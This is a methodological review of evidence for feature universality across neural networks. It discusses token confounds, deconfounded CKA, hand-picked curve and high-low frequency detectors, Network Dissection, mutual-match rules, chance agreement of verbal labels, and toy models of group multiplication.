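Shared input has its clearest effect on features for a single common token, such as "the". Two models with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, receive "the" at exactly the same positions. Suppose the token makes up 1 per cent of the text. Each model has a feature that is active only on "the", and its activation varies by about 20 per cent around its average, for reasons unrelated to the other model. If p is the token's share of the text and v is the relative variation, the correlation between the two features is

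(1 − p) / (1 − p + v²) = 0.99 / 1.03 ≈ 0.96

Two models can have matching features for a common token even if neither model is trained. An untrained model gives each token its own random embedding, and the embeddings of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, so an autoencoder can easily give a common token its own direction. Each layer of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) adds its output to the activations it receives, so much of the embedding can survive into later layers. The match would therefore easily score higher than a baseline with shuffled inputs, but not higher than one that uses an untrained network or a simple indicator of where the token appears.

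Estimates of how common such features are vary widely. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that in a popular set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, 35 to 45 per cent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 per cent mainly reconstruct common token pairs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found only 364 single-token features among 294,912 in autoencoders for the same model, or about 0.1 per cent.

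The definitions account for much of this gap. Cho and colleagues counted only features for complete words, and dropping that condition raised the count to 4,227. They also required the second-strongest of a feature's top 20 activations to be at least 30 per cent weaker than the strongest, which could exclude a feature that is equally active on "the" and "The". The looser definition is more relevant to a universality study, because one token can produce most of the correlation between two features even if they also respond to other tokens.

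Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the abundance of token features to the training data. A few short token sequences occur far more often than others, so an autoencoder can reduce its error most by memorising them. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) makes a related point about the training objective, which rewards reproducing the activations at each token separately. Even a variant that encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features must still reproduce every token's state.

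A single-token feature may also hide finer distinctions. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had features active on every instance of one token, such as the letter P at the start of a word, while larger dictionaries had many P features for different contexts. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the". Two models compared using small dictionaries might therefore match on "the" even if they treat the word differently in mathematics and in fiction.

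### Subtracting what the tokens predict

A researcher can test whether a match goes beyond token identity by removing what the tokens predict and comparing what is left:

1. On one part of the text, calculate each feature's average activation for every token.
2. On the rest of the text, subtract that average from the feature's actual activation at each position.
3. Correlate the remainders for the two features.
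4. Repeat with averages for pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens, wherever a combination is common enough to give a reliable average.

Cunningham and colleagues, for example, found a feature that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other features in the same dictionary covered those in words like "we'll" and "don't". Suppose a feature in model A is active on half of all apostrophes, and a feature in model B on an unrelated half. Their correlation is about 0.5 because both respond only to apostrophes, and it falls to zero after subtracting each feature's average activation for each token. If both features are active on the same half, they still match after the subtraction, and the match needs another explanation, such as the neighbouring tokens.

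The search for a partner should also use the remainders. Searching with raw activations and subtracting the token averages only afterwards will favour partners that share the token over partners that share the context. Lan and colleagues' shared-word filter has a similar bias.

Dooms and Wilhelm added a table to the autoencoder with one vector for each token. The table supplies a basic reconstruction from the token's identity, so the dictionary only has to account for the rest. Fewer than 5 per cent of the features were active on any single token presented alone. In a blind rating of 20 features from each autoencoder, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for an older type. The sample is tiny, as Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge, but the method would suit a universality study well because two models' dictionaries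 could no longer match merely by memorising the same tokens.

An input-only control has to specify how simple its predictor is. A language model's activations depend only on its input text, so a flexible enough predictor with access to the whole text could predict every feature perfectly. Subtracting that prediction would leave nothing to compare, however much the models had learned. The most useful result is a series showing the match that remains after accounting for the last token, then the last two, then the last three. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the activations of GPT-2 small in every layer, so accounting for them could remove much of the apparent agreement in deep layers.

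Comparing models with different tokenizers removes a narrower set of artefacts. Bricken and colleagues found separate features for the letters and the digits in base64, a way of writing data as strings of characters. They traced this split to the tokenizer, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a single digit meant that a letter would come next. The same explanation applies to any model with that tokenizer, but not to one whose tokenizer always separates digits. Changing the tokenizer doesn't help with "the", which is usually a single token in either case.

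Cho and colleagues compared single-token features in GPT-2 and Gemma, which use different tokenizers. They found no overlap in the tokens themselves, but 24 per cent of the GPT-2 features had a Gemma counterpart with a similar verbal description. The share was 33 per cent for proper nouns and 14 per cent for function words. Each feature could be paired with the most similar of many descriptions, and they do not report how many matches to expect by chance, so it is hard to tell whether 24 per cent is a lot.

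Match rates for each layer are more informative than an overall rate, because features close to the input should match most easily. In GPT-2 small, 91 per cent of the single-token features that Cho and colleagues found were in the first layer. In Gemma-2-2B they were spread over many layers, but the researchers used a different detection method for that model, so the difference between the models may not be real. Discarding the first layer may be enough to exclude most single-token features in some models but not in others.

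### Removing input similarity from whole-layer scores

Shared inputs also inflate scores for entire layers. If two photographs have similar pixels, they will probably have similar activations in the early layers of any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove this effect before comparing networks. For each network, they list the similarity between every pair of images in a table K, and do the same for the raw pixels in a table K⁰. They find the number α for which αK⁰ fits K best, and keep the remainder:

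K − αK⁰

They then compute CKA from the two networks' remainders.

Their first example uses the first layer of an image classifier. They made two random networks by adding large random numbers to all the weights of a trained one. The random pair had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained classifier and a copy trained further on other images. The correction reversed the order, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. But the example used only 20 images, and with so few inputs CKA is high even between unrelated layers. With an effective dimension of 8, unrelated layers would average about 0.42, so the random pair's corrected score of 0.43 may be mostly chance.

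A larger test is more convincing. Cui and colleagues compared 50 classifiers trained on small photographs with one trained on ImageNet. They counted how many of the 50 pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks, which they made either by adding noise to trained weights or by shuffling them. These are the shares for successive blocks of layers:

| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled | Corrected, noise | Corrected, shuffled |
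|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

In the third and fourth blocks, plain CKA could miss something the trained networks shared, because random networks also scored highly. Correcting for shared input can therefore strengthen the evidence for universality as well as weaken it. The choice of random network also matters, since in the third block plain CKA detected every trained pair against one kind and none against the other.

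From the fifth block on, the trained pairs were practically indistinguishable from random ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers really differ because the two datasets contain different kinds of objects. The correction may also work less well there, since it assumes that pixel similarity contributes proportionally to K. When they subtracted the previous layer's similarity instead, detection improved in deep blocks, but this also discarded whatever the networks shared up to that point.

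Subtracting pixel similarity can remove too much even in early layers. If two networks both learn to represent brightness, part of that shared representation disappears with the pixels. Reporting the raw and corrected scores together avoids treating either as the true similarity. (Mahner and colleagues, in their survey of 162 image models, likewise used both untrained networks and raw pixels as baselines.)

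### Shared data and shared computation

A defender of universality can reply that these controls are unfair. The hypothesis is that networks develop the same features, whatever the reason. If two models both learn to detect French because both trained on French text, they have still learned the same feature. On this view, shared data explains universality, so controls that subtract the data's effects remove the phenomenon itself.

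This is right about training data, but not necessarily about the text used for the comparison. Two trained models may have learned the same thing because their training texts were alike. An untrained model has had no training text, so if it matches a trained model as well as another trained model does, the match must come from the comparison text, the architecture or the autoencoder. If the two trained models match clearly better than that, shared training data can explain their match, even if simple token statistics would predict it.

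Features close to the input also needn't be trivial. When Cunningham and colleagues removed their apostrophe feature, the prediction for "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English, fell most, so the model was evidently using the feature. Cho and colleagues tested single-token features on a much larger scale, by removing each one and measuring how strongly the model then predicted the feature's own token. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, this lowered the prediction significantly more than removing other features of similar strength did. Removing early-layer features disrupted later layers more, while removing late-layer features had a larger direct effect on the output.

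These effects were usually small. The average change for common nouns was 0.06 logits (the raw scores behind a model's predictions), and for 87 per cent of these features it was no more than 0.1. The test also measures use only indirectly, because a word such as "Manhattan" rarely follows itself, so a model seldom has to predict it twice in a row. A feature's role also depended on the autoencoder. With one family of autoencoders, the token kept roughly its previous rank among the predictions in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, which suggests that other features could compensate.

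A match on a single-token feature can be genuine, and the feature can matter to both models, without the models computing the same thing. The correlation of 0.96 between two "the" features depends only on where the word occurs, and would be the same if one model used its feature to predict a noun and the other didn't use its own.

Bricken and colleagues suggest a way to test separately whether a network uses a feature. An autoencoder learns from a layer's activations without information about how later parts of the network use them, so any sensible effect a feature has on the output must come from the model, not the data. For instance, their feature for "the" in mathematical text raised the predictions for words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A researcher could remove the matched features from both models and check whether the same predictions change, with an untrained network as the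 baseline. The untrained network may well have a feature for "the", but that feature would not systematically raise the prediction for "theorem".

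## Features matched by recognition or by verbal label

A researcher who compares features by correlation can get a baseline by repeating the calculation on shuffled inputs or an untrained network. But much of the best-known evidence for universality doesn't include a measured similarity. Instead, someone judged two features to be the same by looking at them, or a person or language model gave both the same description.

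### Curve detectors in four networks

Olah and colleagues showed examples of two kinds of feature in each of four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. A curve detector responds to curved lines and boundaries in one orientation. A high-low frequency detector responds to fine detail on one side of its patch of the image and smoothness on the other, a pattern common where a sharp object meets a blurred background. They also mentioned finding such features in InceptionV3, in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects, and in plain networks trained from scratch.

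The evidence for curve detectors from InceptionV1 alone is very good. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten neurons in one layer. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each image activated the neuron being tested. The labels separated cleanly by activation. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised the neurons' activations to 24 standard deviations above average. Olah and colleagues add that one can read a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights, and that setting the weights by hand to follow it largely reproduces the neurons' behaviour.

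For the other networks, the published evidence is mostly pictures. Cammarata and colleagues planned to publish a separate comparison of curve detectors across models, but Distill, the online journal that published the series, doesn't list one among its articles.

InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and Olah and colleagues went through its early layers neuron by neuron. But they don't report how many neurons they inspected in AlexNet or VGG19 before choosing the ones pictured, or how many candidates looked right at first and then failed a closer check. They write that curve detectors appear in "every non-trivial vision model we've carefully examined", but it's unclear how many models that includes.

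These counts matter because choosing the most curve-like neuron from several hundred is a best-match search, with similarity judged by eye, so some resemblance is guaranteed. An easy control would have been to pick the most curve-like neurons from untrained networks as well, and to have someone judge all the pictures without knowing which network each came from.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) provides more evidence. The researchers found 15 of these detectors in one layer of InceptionV1 and counterparts in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each network the detectors form a family that covers all orientations, which is much harder to explain by a lucky choice than a single similar neuron would be. They also sit at similar depths, between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. This similarity is impressive if the researchers searched every layer, but much less so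 if they only looked about a third of the way in. The article doesn't make clear which they did.

The researchers then examined the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In all three, the detectors combine one group of inputs that responds to fine detail with another that responds to smooth areas, placed on opposite sides. This shows more than a resemblance between the detectors, but selection accounts for part of it, because a neuron chosen for preferring detail on one side and smoothness on the other must receive both signals. It is more informative that the inputs mostly have no orientation of their own, since the networks could instead have built these detectors from earlier ones that were already oriented.

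### The streetlight effect

In an old joke, a drunk looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. The streetlight effect is the bias that comes from searching where recognition is easy. Cammarata and colleagues are open about why they chose curves: artificial curves are simple to generate, the neurons lie only a few layers from the input, and curve detectors are a modest step beyond the edge detectors that everyone accepts. Those are good reasons if one wants to show that a neuron can have a clear meaning. They are poor reasons for treating curve detectors as typical when estimating how many features are shared. (Induction heads, the best-known recurring components of language models, raise the same worry, since they have a simple and recognisable behaviour.)

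High-low frequency detectors are a partial answer to the concern that researchers find only features they already have in mind. Nobody had expected these detectors, and the researchers noticed them while working through the early layers of InceptionV1. But when they turned to other networks, they were looking for a known pattern, so they would have missed any feature that is common in ResNets and absent from InceptionV1.

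*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed, even in the network where they had studied such detectors most closely. Inspecting one neuron at a time could not reveal them. Some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable also helped represent interpretable features.

The streetlight effect would do little harm if easy and hard features were equally likely to recur. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, give a reason to doubt that they are. They trained networks on artificial data in which they controlled every feature. In one dataset, each input was a string of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires an "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two conditions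 holds) and so needs at least one more layer.

The easy features led to more consistent representations across training runs than the hard ones, so a sample of easy features will tend to exaggerate how much networks share. Hermann and Lampinen also found that networks trained to report both an easy and a hard feature had representations very similar to those of networks trained to report only the easy one. Whole-layer similarity scores are therefore also biased toward easy features, since two networks could score highly because they agree on those while handling the hard ones quite differently.

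A second dataset had pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape predicted the correct answer equally well, the networks mainly represented colour. When shape and texture were equally predictive, they mainly represented shape. Colour was also the easiest feature to read from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. So what an architecture makes easy to read before training seems to influence what the network learns, which would help networks of similar design learn the same features.

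However, the features that are easy for a network aren't always the ones that are easy for a person. People have no trouble seeing texture, which came last in these experiments. They show that the direction of the bias is plausible, but they can't show how large it is for curve detectors or for features of language models.

### Ten matches, three possibilities

Suppose network A has 1,000 features, of which a person would recognise 20 at a glance. A researcher publishes ten striking matches between those features and features of network B. All three of the following cases would allow this:

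| Case | Recognisable features shared | Other features shared | Total shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 20 | 882 of 980 | 90% |
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 1% |

In the first two cases, the researcher has 18 matches and shows the best ten. In the third, the researcher shows every match. The published figures would look equally convincing in all three cases.

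Reporting that 18 of 20 candidates had matched would rule out the third case but not the first two, and the share of features with a match differs between those two by a factor of 50. A small sample of features, chosen without regard to whether they are recognisable, would tell them apart. If 30 features were drawn at random from the full 1,000, about 27 would have a match in the first case and probably none or one in the second. If none of the 30 had a match, the share for the whole network would very likely be below 10 per cent.

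Most of those 30 features would mean nothing to the person looking at them, so nobody could match them by eye. Matching a random sample requires a rule that also works on unrecognisable features.

### Scoring every unit

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human eye with a fixed list of 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. They assembled a collection of images in which people had marked where most of these concepts appear, down to the pixel. For every unit in a layer, they then did the following:

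1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all image positions.
2. Highlight the parts of each image where the unit exceeds that level.
3. For each concept, divide the area that is both highlighted and marked with the concept by the area that is either.
4. If the best of these scores is above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for that concept.

The cut-off is not as low as it looks, because the highlighted area is small. If that area fell at random, the average score for any one concept would be at most about 0.005. The best of 1,197 scores will be higher than this average, especially as some concepts appear in only ten images or so, but it is hard to say how much higher.

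Bau and colleagues measured the baseline directly by repeating their whole search for concept detectors after a random rotation, which loses no information. They applied the rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Arbitrary directions would therefore give about a fifth of the original count, and the rest depends on the individual units.

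Scoring every unit also shows what fraction of them match a concept. A results page from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, reports that 13 of the 96 units in one network's first layer covered seven concepts, with several units sharing the label "veined". Hand-picked pictures from the same layer could easily have suggested that most of its units had a clear meaning.

Another problem with the fixed list is that a unit scores badly if it detects something not on it. In the first layer of an AlexNet, human raters agreed on what 57 of the 96 units detected, but judged the automatic label to be a good description for only 37 per cent of those. In the fifth layer, which has more detectors for objects and their parts, the figure was 71 per cent. A missing concept can also produce a misleading label. One neuron in InceptionV1 seems to detect whiskers pointing left, and the method's best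 label for it is "cat". Matching by label would pair it with a cat detector in another network.

Bau and colleagues retrained their network three times from new random weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time. They connect this with earlier reports that networks converge, but similar counts are only weak evidence for universality, because two copies could each have detectors for 50 concepts and share only 25 of them. One could run a better test with the existing data by counting the concepts that have detectors in both copies and comparing that count with the overlap between rotated versions of the copies.

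### The mutual-match rule

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a way to match units across models without a list of concepts. The researchers compared eight vision models, three that generate images and five that analyse them. They had a generator produce 1,600 images, passed these to an analysing model, and correlated every unit in the generator with every unit in the analysing model across all images and positions. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. They then looked for generator units with partners in all the analysing models, and grouped near-duplicates. The search typically found about 50 concepts, including object contours, noses and the colour red.

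The rule sets no minimum correlation, so it will find pairs even between unrelated networks. Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each and all of the million correlations between them are independent noise. Two units are mutual best matches if their correlation is the highest of the 1,999 that involve either unit. The probability of this is one in 1,999, so about 500 of the million pairs will qualify, and half of all units will have a partner. About 3 per cent of units will have a partner in each of five networks. Accepting the top five matches instead of only the best, as the researchers did, raises these numbers.

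Real correlations aren't independent, so the number of mutual pairs expected by chance could be anything from one to hundreds. If every unit mostly follows one broad property of the images, such as brightness, all units of one network may correlate best with the same unit in the other, leaving a single mutual pair. *Rosetta Neurons* gives no null baseline and doesn't compare the 50 concepts with the number of units searched. The pictures make it hard to believe that the matches are mere noise, but they don't show whether the 50 concepts are most of what these models represent or a tiny part of it.

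Like any method that matches single neurons, the rule misses features that one of the models spreads over several neurons. It can also accept the wrong pairs. The researchers searched one class of image at a time, such as pictures of a single dog breed, and on such pictures a fur detector and a dog-body detector would be active in much the same places. They acknowledge the risk of spurious correlations and give the example of two models' "tongue" units, which were active where a dog's tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible. For a pair of units that respond to red, a map of the red pixels might match each unit about as well as the units match each other.

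*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what was missing from the earlier study, which several of the same researchers had worked on. They accepted only mutual best matches, and compared language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. Untrained networks produced few matches, and their number didn't grow systematically with network size. In trained networks, the number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7.

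With a power below 1, the number of matches rises as models grow, but their share falls. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With a power of 0.6, the number of matched neurons would grow about tenfold, and their share would drop to about a fifth of what it was. A gallery of matches from the largest models would therefore look the most impressive, even though those models have the smallest share of matched neurons.

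They also tested whether matched neurons are easier to recognise than others. They had a language model judge whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron showed a single coherent feature, using five sets of 100 matched neurons and five comparable sets of unmatched ones. As the vision models got larger, the share judged coherent rose for matched neurons and fell for unmatched ones. If recognisable neurons are also the ones that recur, matches chosen for being recognisable will exaggerate universality, especially in larger models.

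### A denominator without a baseline

Counting every feature isn't enough if the threshold for a match has no justification. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) matched 12,288 autoencoder features from Mamba-130m with features from the transformer Pythia-70m. Mamba compresses the preceding text into a state of fixed size. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98 per cent of the Mamba features were strongly aligned with a Pythia feature.

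"Strongly aligned" meant a best score above 0.35. They chose this threshold after seeing that the best scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. With a threshold of 0.42, no feature would have counted as strongly aligned. Even the most similar pair was active together on less than half of the tokens that activated either feature. They acknowledge that they had no null baseline. A feature that is active on 40 per cent of tokens will score 0.4 with any feature that is always active, whatever the first one responds to. The best scores of over 12,000 features fall within a suspiciously narrow range, and very active features would be one explanation.

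The study has even less evidence for its explanation of the differences between the models. Nagaraj and colleagues compare a Pythia feature that responds to times in tables with a Mamba feature that responds to several unrelated things, and suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine them in one feature. They present this as a hypothesis, and three text snippets per feature can't support a stronger claim.

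### Two features called "legal text"

Researchers now usually interpret a feature by reading the examples that activate it most strongly and writing a description, though they often have a language model write it. Comparing descriptions avoids the problems of aligning two networks, but the same description can be true of two features that have little in common.

Suppose 500 passages in a collection of 10,000 are legal text. A feature in model A is active on 250 passages, mainly contracts, and a feature in model B is active on 250, mainly court judgments. Neither is active on any non-legal passage, and both are labeled "legal text".

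| | Only A active | Only B active | Both active | Neither active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal passages | 200 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Other passages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,500 |

Of the 450 passages that activate either feature, only 50 activate both. The correlation over the whole collection is 0.18, and it is positive only because both features are inactive on the 9,500 non-legal passages. Within the legal passages the correlation is −0.6, so when one feature is active, the other usually isn't.

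Testing a description on held-out text shows that it is too broad only if the inactive examples are difficult. In the test that Heap and colleagues used on random networks, a language model has to judge from the description alone where a feature is active. Suppose half of the test passages activate A's feature and the rest are a random selection of those that don't. Given the label "legal text", the model judges every active passage correctly and is wrong on only about 3 per cent of the inactive ones, because few of them are legal. The label therefore scores 99 per cent for A's feature, and it also scores 99 per cent for B's. If all the inactive passages were legal, the score would fall to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

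Dravid and colleagues provide a real case. They took two neurons that were both active on JavaScript in a general collection of text, one with a match in another language model and one without. They then used each neuron to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in several programming languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the matched neuron scored 0.98 and the unmatched one 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for a random selection. The second neuron seems to respond to web programming in general. Both would have been "JavaScript neurons" to someone who read only the original examples. (This is a single pair, so it doesn't establish that matched neurons are usually the more precise.)

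### Descriptions that change with the dataset

A neuron's description also depends on the text its examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early language model, using four collections of sentences. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active for questions about the meaning of songs. On one set of Wikipedia sentences, it was most active for historical events, or perhaps for sentences that begin with a date. On novels, it was most active for sentences about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies.

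To test how general this was, two annotators looked at each of several sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

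The 14 per cent is a null baseline for human recognition, which few studies that rely on judgement have. It shows that the annotators weren't just imagining patterns, though they differed considerably in how readily they saw them. The 82 per cent is more damaging, because if almost any direction looks meaningful, finding a meaningful direction in each of two models is weak evidence that they learned the same thing. The rotation experiment in *Network Dissection* tested whether units match specific concepts, not whether people could see any pattern at all, and it used different networks and layers. These differences may explain why its result seems to conflict with this one.

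Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space and each show only a narrow part of what a neuron responds to. Some meanings did hold across datasets. For about 2 per cent of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, the figure was 23 to 30 per cent.

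Labelling neurons by the sentences that activate them most can mislead a comparison of two networks in either direction. Someone who describes one model's neurons using Quora and another's using Wikipedia could give different labels to identical neurons. Using the same text for both avoids that problem but can produce false agreement, because a few unusual sentences activate many neurons. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1 per cent of sentences filled 48 per cent of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists, and one sentence about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Several neurons looked like detectors for nested quotation marks. Two models could easily both appear to have such detectors if the same odd sentences strongly activate neurons in each.

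Using more varied text helps guard against the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a study of neurons that predict a particular next word, counts the sources of each neuron's top examples and finds that every set came from at least two parts of a large mixed collection. Two is a low minimum, and the illusion could still occur, as the paper notes, but the count takes little work and any study that relies on descriptions could report it.

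### How often labels agree by chance

Labels need a baseline just as correlations do. If a share q₁ of features has the first label, q₂ the second and so on, two features picked at random will have the same label with probability

q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …

If features are sorted into five equally common categories, two features paired at random will share a label 20 per cent of the time. If the categories' shares are 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, this chance agreement is about 33 per cent. If 60 per cent of matched pairs share a label in the second case, the chance-corrected agreement is (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 40 per cent. Broader categories raise the raw agreement without making the features any more alike.

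A shared label is weaker evidence that two features match if the researcher searched for a partner with that label. If 1 per cent of the 10,000 features in model B concern legal text, a legal feature in model A has about 100 candidate partners, and the search is practically certain to find one. More specific labels reduce the problem, but then someone has to decide whether "contract clauses" and "terms of sale" are the same, and that decision needs a baseline too. Word lists, such as those Lan and colleagues used to group features by meaning, are also coarse labels.

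A better approach is to use labels only to propose pairs, then compare activations on inputs chosen to separate the two features. For the legal features, one would collect passages that activate only one of them, work out how the two sets differ, and write or find new passages of each kind. If the features are the same, their activations should rise and fall together on the new passages. If one responds more to contracts and the other to judgments, a few dozen passages will show it.

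Vision researchers already have the tools for this. Pictures of fur coats and of hairless dogs could help them distinguish a fur detector from a dog-body detector. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of every orientation and curvature, and a series of shapes that change gradually from sharp angles to smooth arcs, and recorded how strongly the neurons responded to each. The same drawings would work in AlexNet or VGG19. Researchers could then measure how similar the response maps are instead of judging whether two pictures look alike, and compute the same measure for other neurons in the layer and for untrained networks.

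### What examples are good for

In fairness, the early work never claimed to measure the rate at which features recur. Distill describes the series as "early stage exploratory research", and Olah and colleagues leave open whether their low-level features are the exception or the rule. A few good examples are enough to show that some features beyond the first layer recur in different architectures, so the lack of a denominator doesn't weaken that claim.

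This work may have had to begin with people recognizing features, because nobody can write a matching rule for high-low frequency detectors, or draw test images for them, before someone has noticed that they exist. *Network Dissection* had a denominator from the start, but its list of concepts had no good label for many units that people later found easy to describe.

An existence claim requires that the matches be real, and the evidence for this is fairly good for both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Researchers have carefully established what both do in InceptionV1. In other networks, the high-low frequency detectors cover all orientations and have similar inputs, which would be a strange coincidence if the matches weren't real. The evidence for curve detectors outside InceptionV1 is weaker, but it would be surprising if it were wrong. Neither family lets us estimate how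 many of InceptionV1's other neurons have counterparts in other networks.

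## Circuits in small networks trained on known tasks

It is much easier to check whether two networks compute the same thing when they are small and trained on mathematical tasks. Nobody can run AlexNet and InceptionV1 on every possible photograph to compare their curve detectors. With a small network, the researcher knows the right answer to every input, can run all the inputs, can train hundreds of copies with little compute and can read every weight. If two copies still seem to have different circuits, the cause can't be a poor dictionary or an unlucky sample of text.

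### Multiplying matrices to combine rearrangements

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine the elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be done in sequence and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. Given two rearrangements, a and b, the network must output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing both in sequence.

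The algorithm they expected comes from representation theory, which replaces each element g with a matrix ρ(g) so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply ρ(ab) by the inverse of ρ(c) and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c = ab.

Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, the basic ones that make up all the others. The card group has six useful ones. For example, the "sign" representation records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" one uses 4 × 4 matrices. The predicted circuits therefore form a family, with one circuit per representation, and a network can use several at once.

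In the network they studied most closely, the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs. This figure needs a null baseline, because any network that answers correctly will agree with the prediction to some extent. For example, a lookup table could give the right answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0. Its correlation with the prediction from a representation of d × d matrices would be d/√119, which is 0.09 for sign and 0.37 for standard. Together, these two representations would account for 14 per cent of the variation in the table's scores. The real network's outputs clearly reflect more than correct answers. Their correlations were 0.51 for sign and 0.77 for standard, and they had no correlation with the other four representations, for which the lookup table's correlations would be between 0.37 and 0.55.

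Chughtai and colleagues then trained two architectures, a network with one hidden layer and a small transformer, on seven groups with four seeds each. For every group and architecture, the representations a network had learned accounted on average for at least 93 per cent of the variation in its input and output weights. They also accounted for at least 83 per cent in the hidden layer, but most of that was ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately. The product ρ(ab), which is central to the algorithm, made up only 8 to 17 per cent. Removing it ruined performance, which shows that the networks depend on it but not how they compute it.

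### Which representations a network picks

The family appeared in every group and both architectures, but which of its members appeared varied between networks. Across 50 seeds on the card group, the sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the largest never appeared. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. They usually learned the sign representation first and the others in no strict order of size. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their results support weak universality (shared principles, with somewhat arbitrary details) and contradict strong universality (the same features and circuits every time).

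"Arbitrary" is a slight overstatement for the card group, since some representations were much more common than others. For simpler groups it is almost literally true. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified two-layer network that trains on every pair of elements, and proves that each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation. If the order of the elements doesn't matter, as in addition, the neuron settles on whichever representation happens to be strongest in its starting weights, and all the non-trivial ones are equally likely. For groups in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists the probability of each choice as an open problem.

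If each neuron learns a representation at random, the overlap between two networks depends on their width. Two wide enough networks would learn the same set of representations, because each would have neurons for all of them. A narrow network may learn only a few. For example, there are 56 possible representations for addition modulo 113. If two networks each learn five of these at random, they will have about 0.45 in common on average.

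### Matrices or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five items and 100 on rearrangements of six, and found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the trivial case of the sign representation, whose matrices are 1 × 1.

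In their account, a typical neuron tests one fact about the result, such as whether card 1 ends up in position 5. The first rearrangement sends card 1 to some intermediate position, and the second sends the card in some intermediate position to position 5. The neuron adds one number for each of these two intermediate positions, and the numbers cancel if the positions are the same, so a sum of zero means that card 1 ends up in position 5. There are 25 such combinations of card and position, and together they identify the answer. The rearrangements that send card 1 to a given position form a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

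The two readings agree on much of the evidence, so only some observations can separate them:

| Observation | Matrix reading | Coset reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs follow the diagonal sums | Predicts it | Predicts it | Both groups found it |
| Hidden layer contains matrix products | Predicts it | Doesn't need it | Chughtai found it, Stander didn't |
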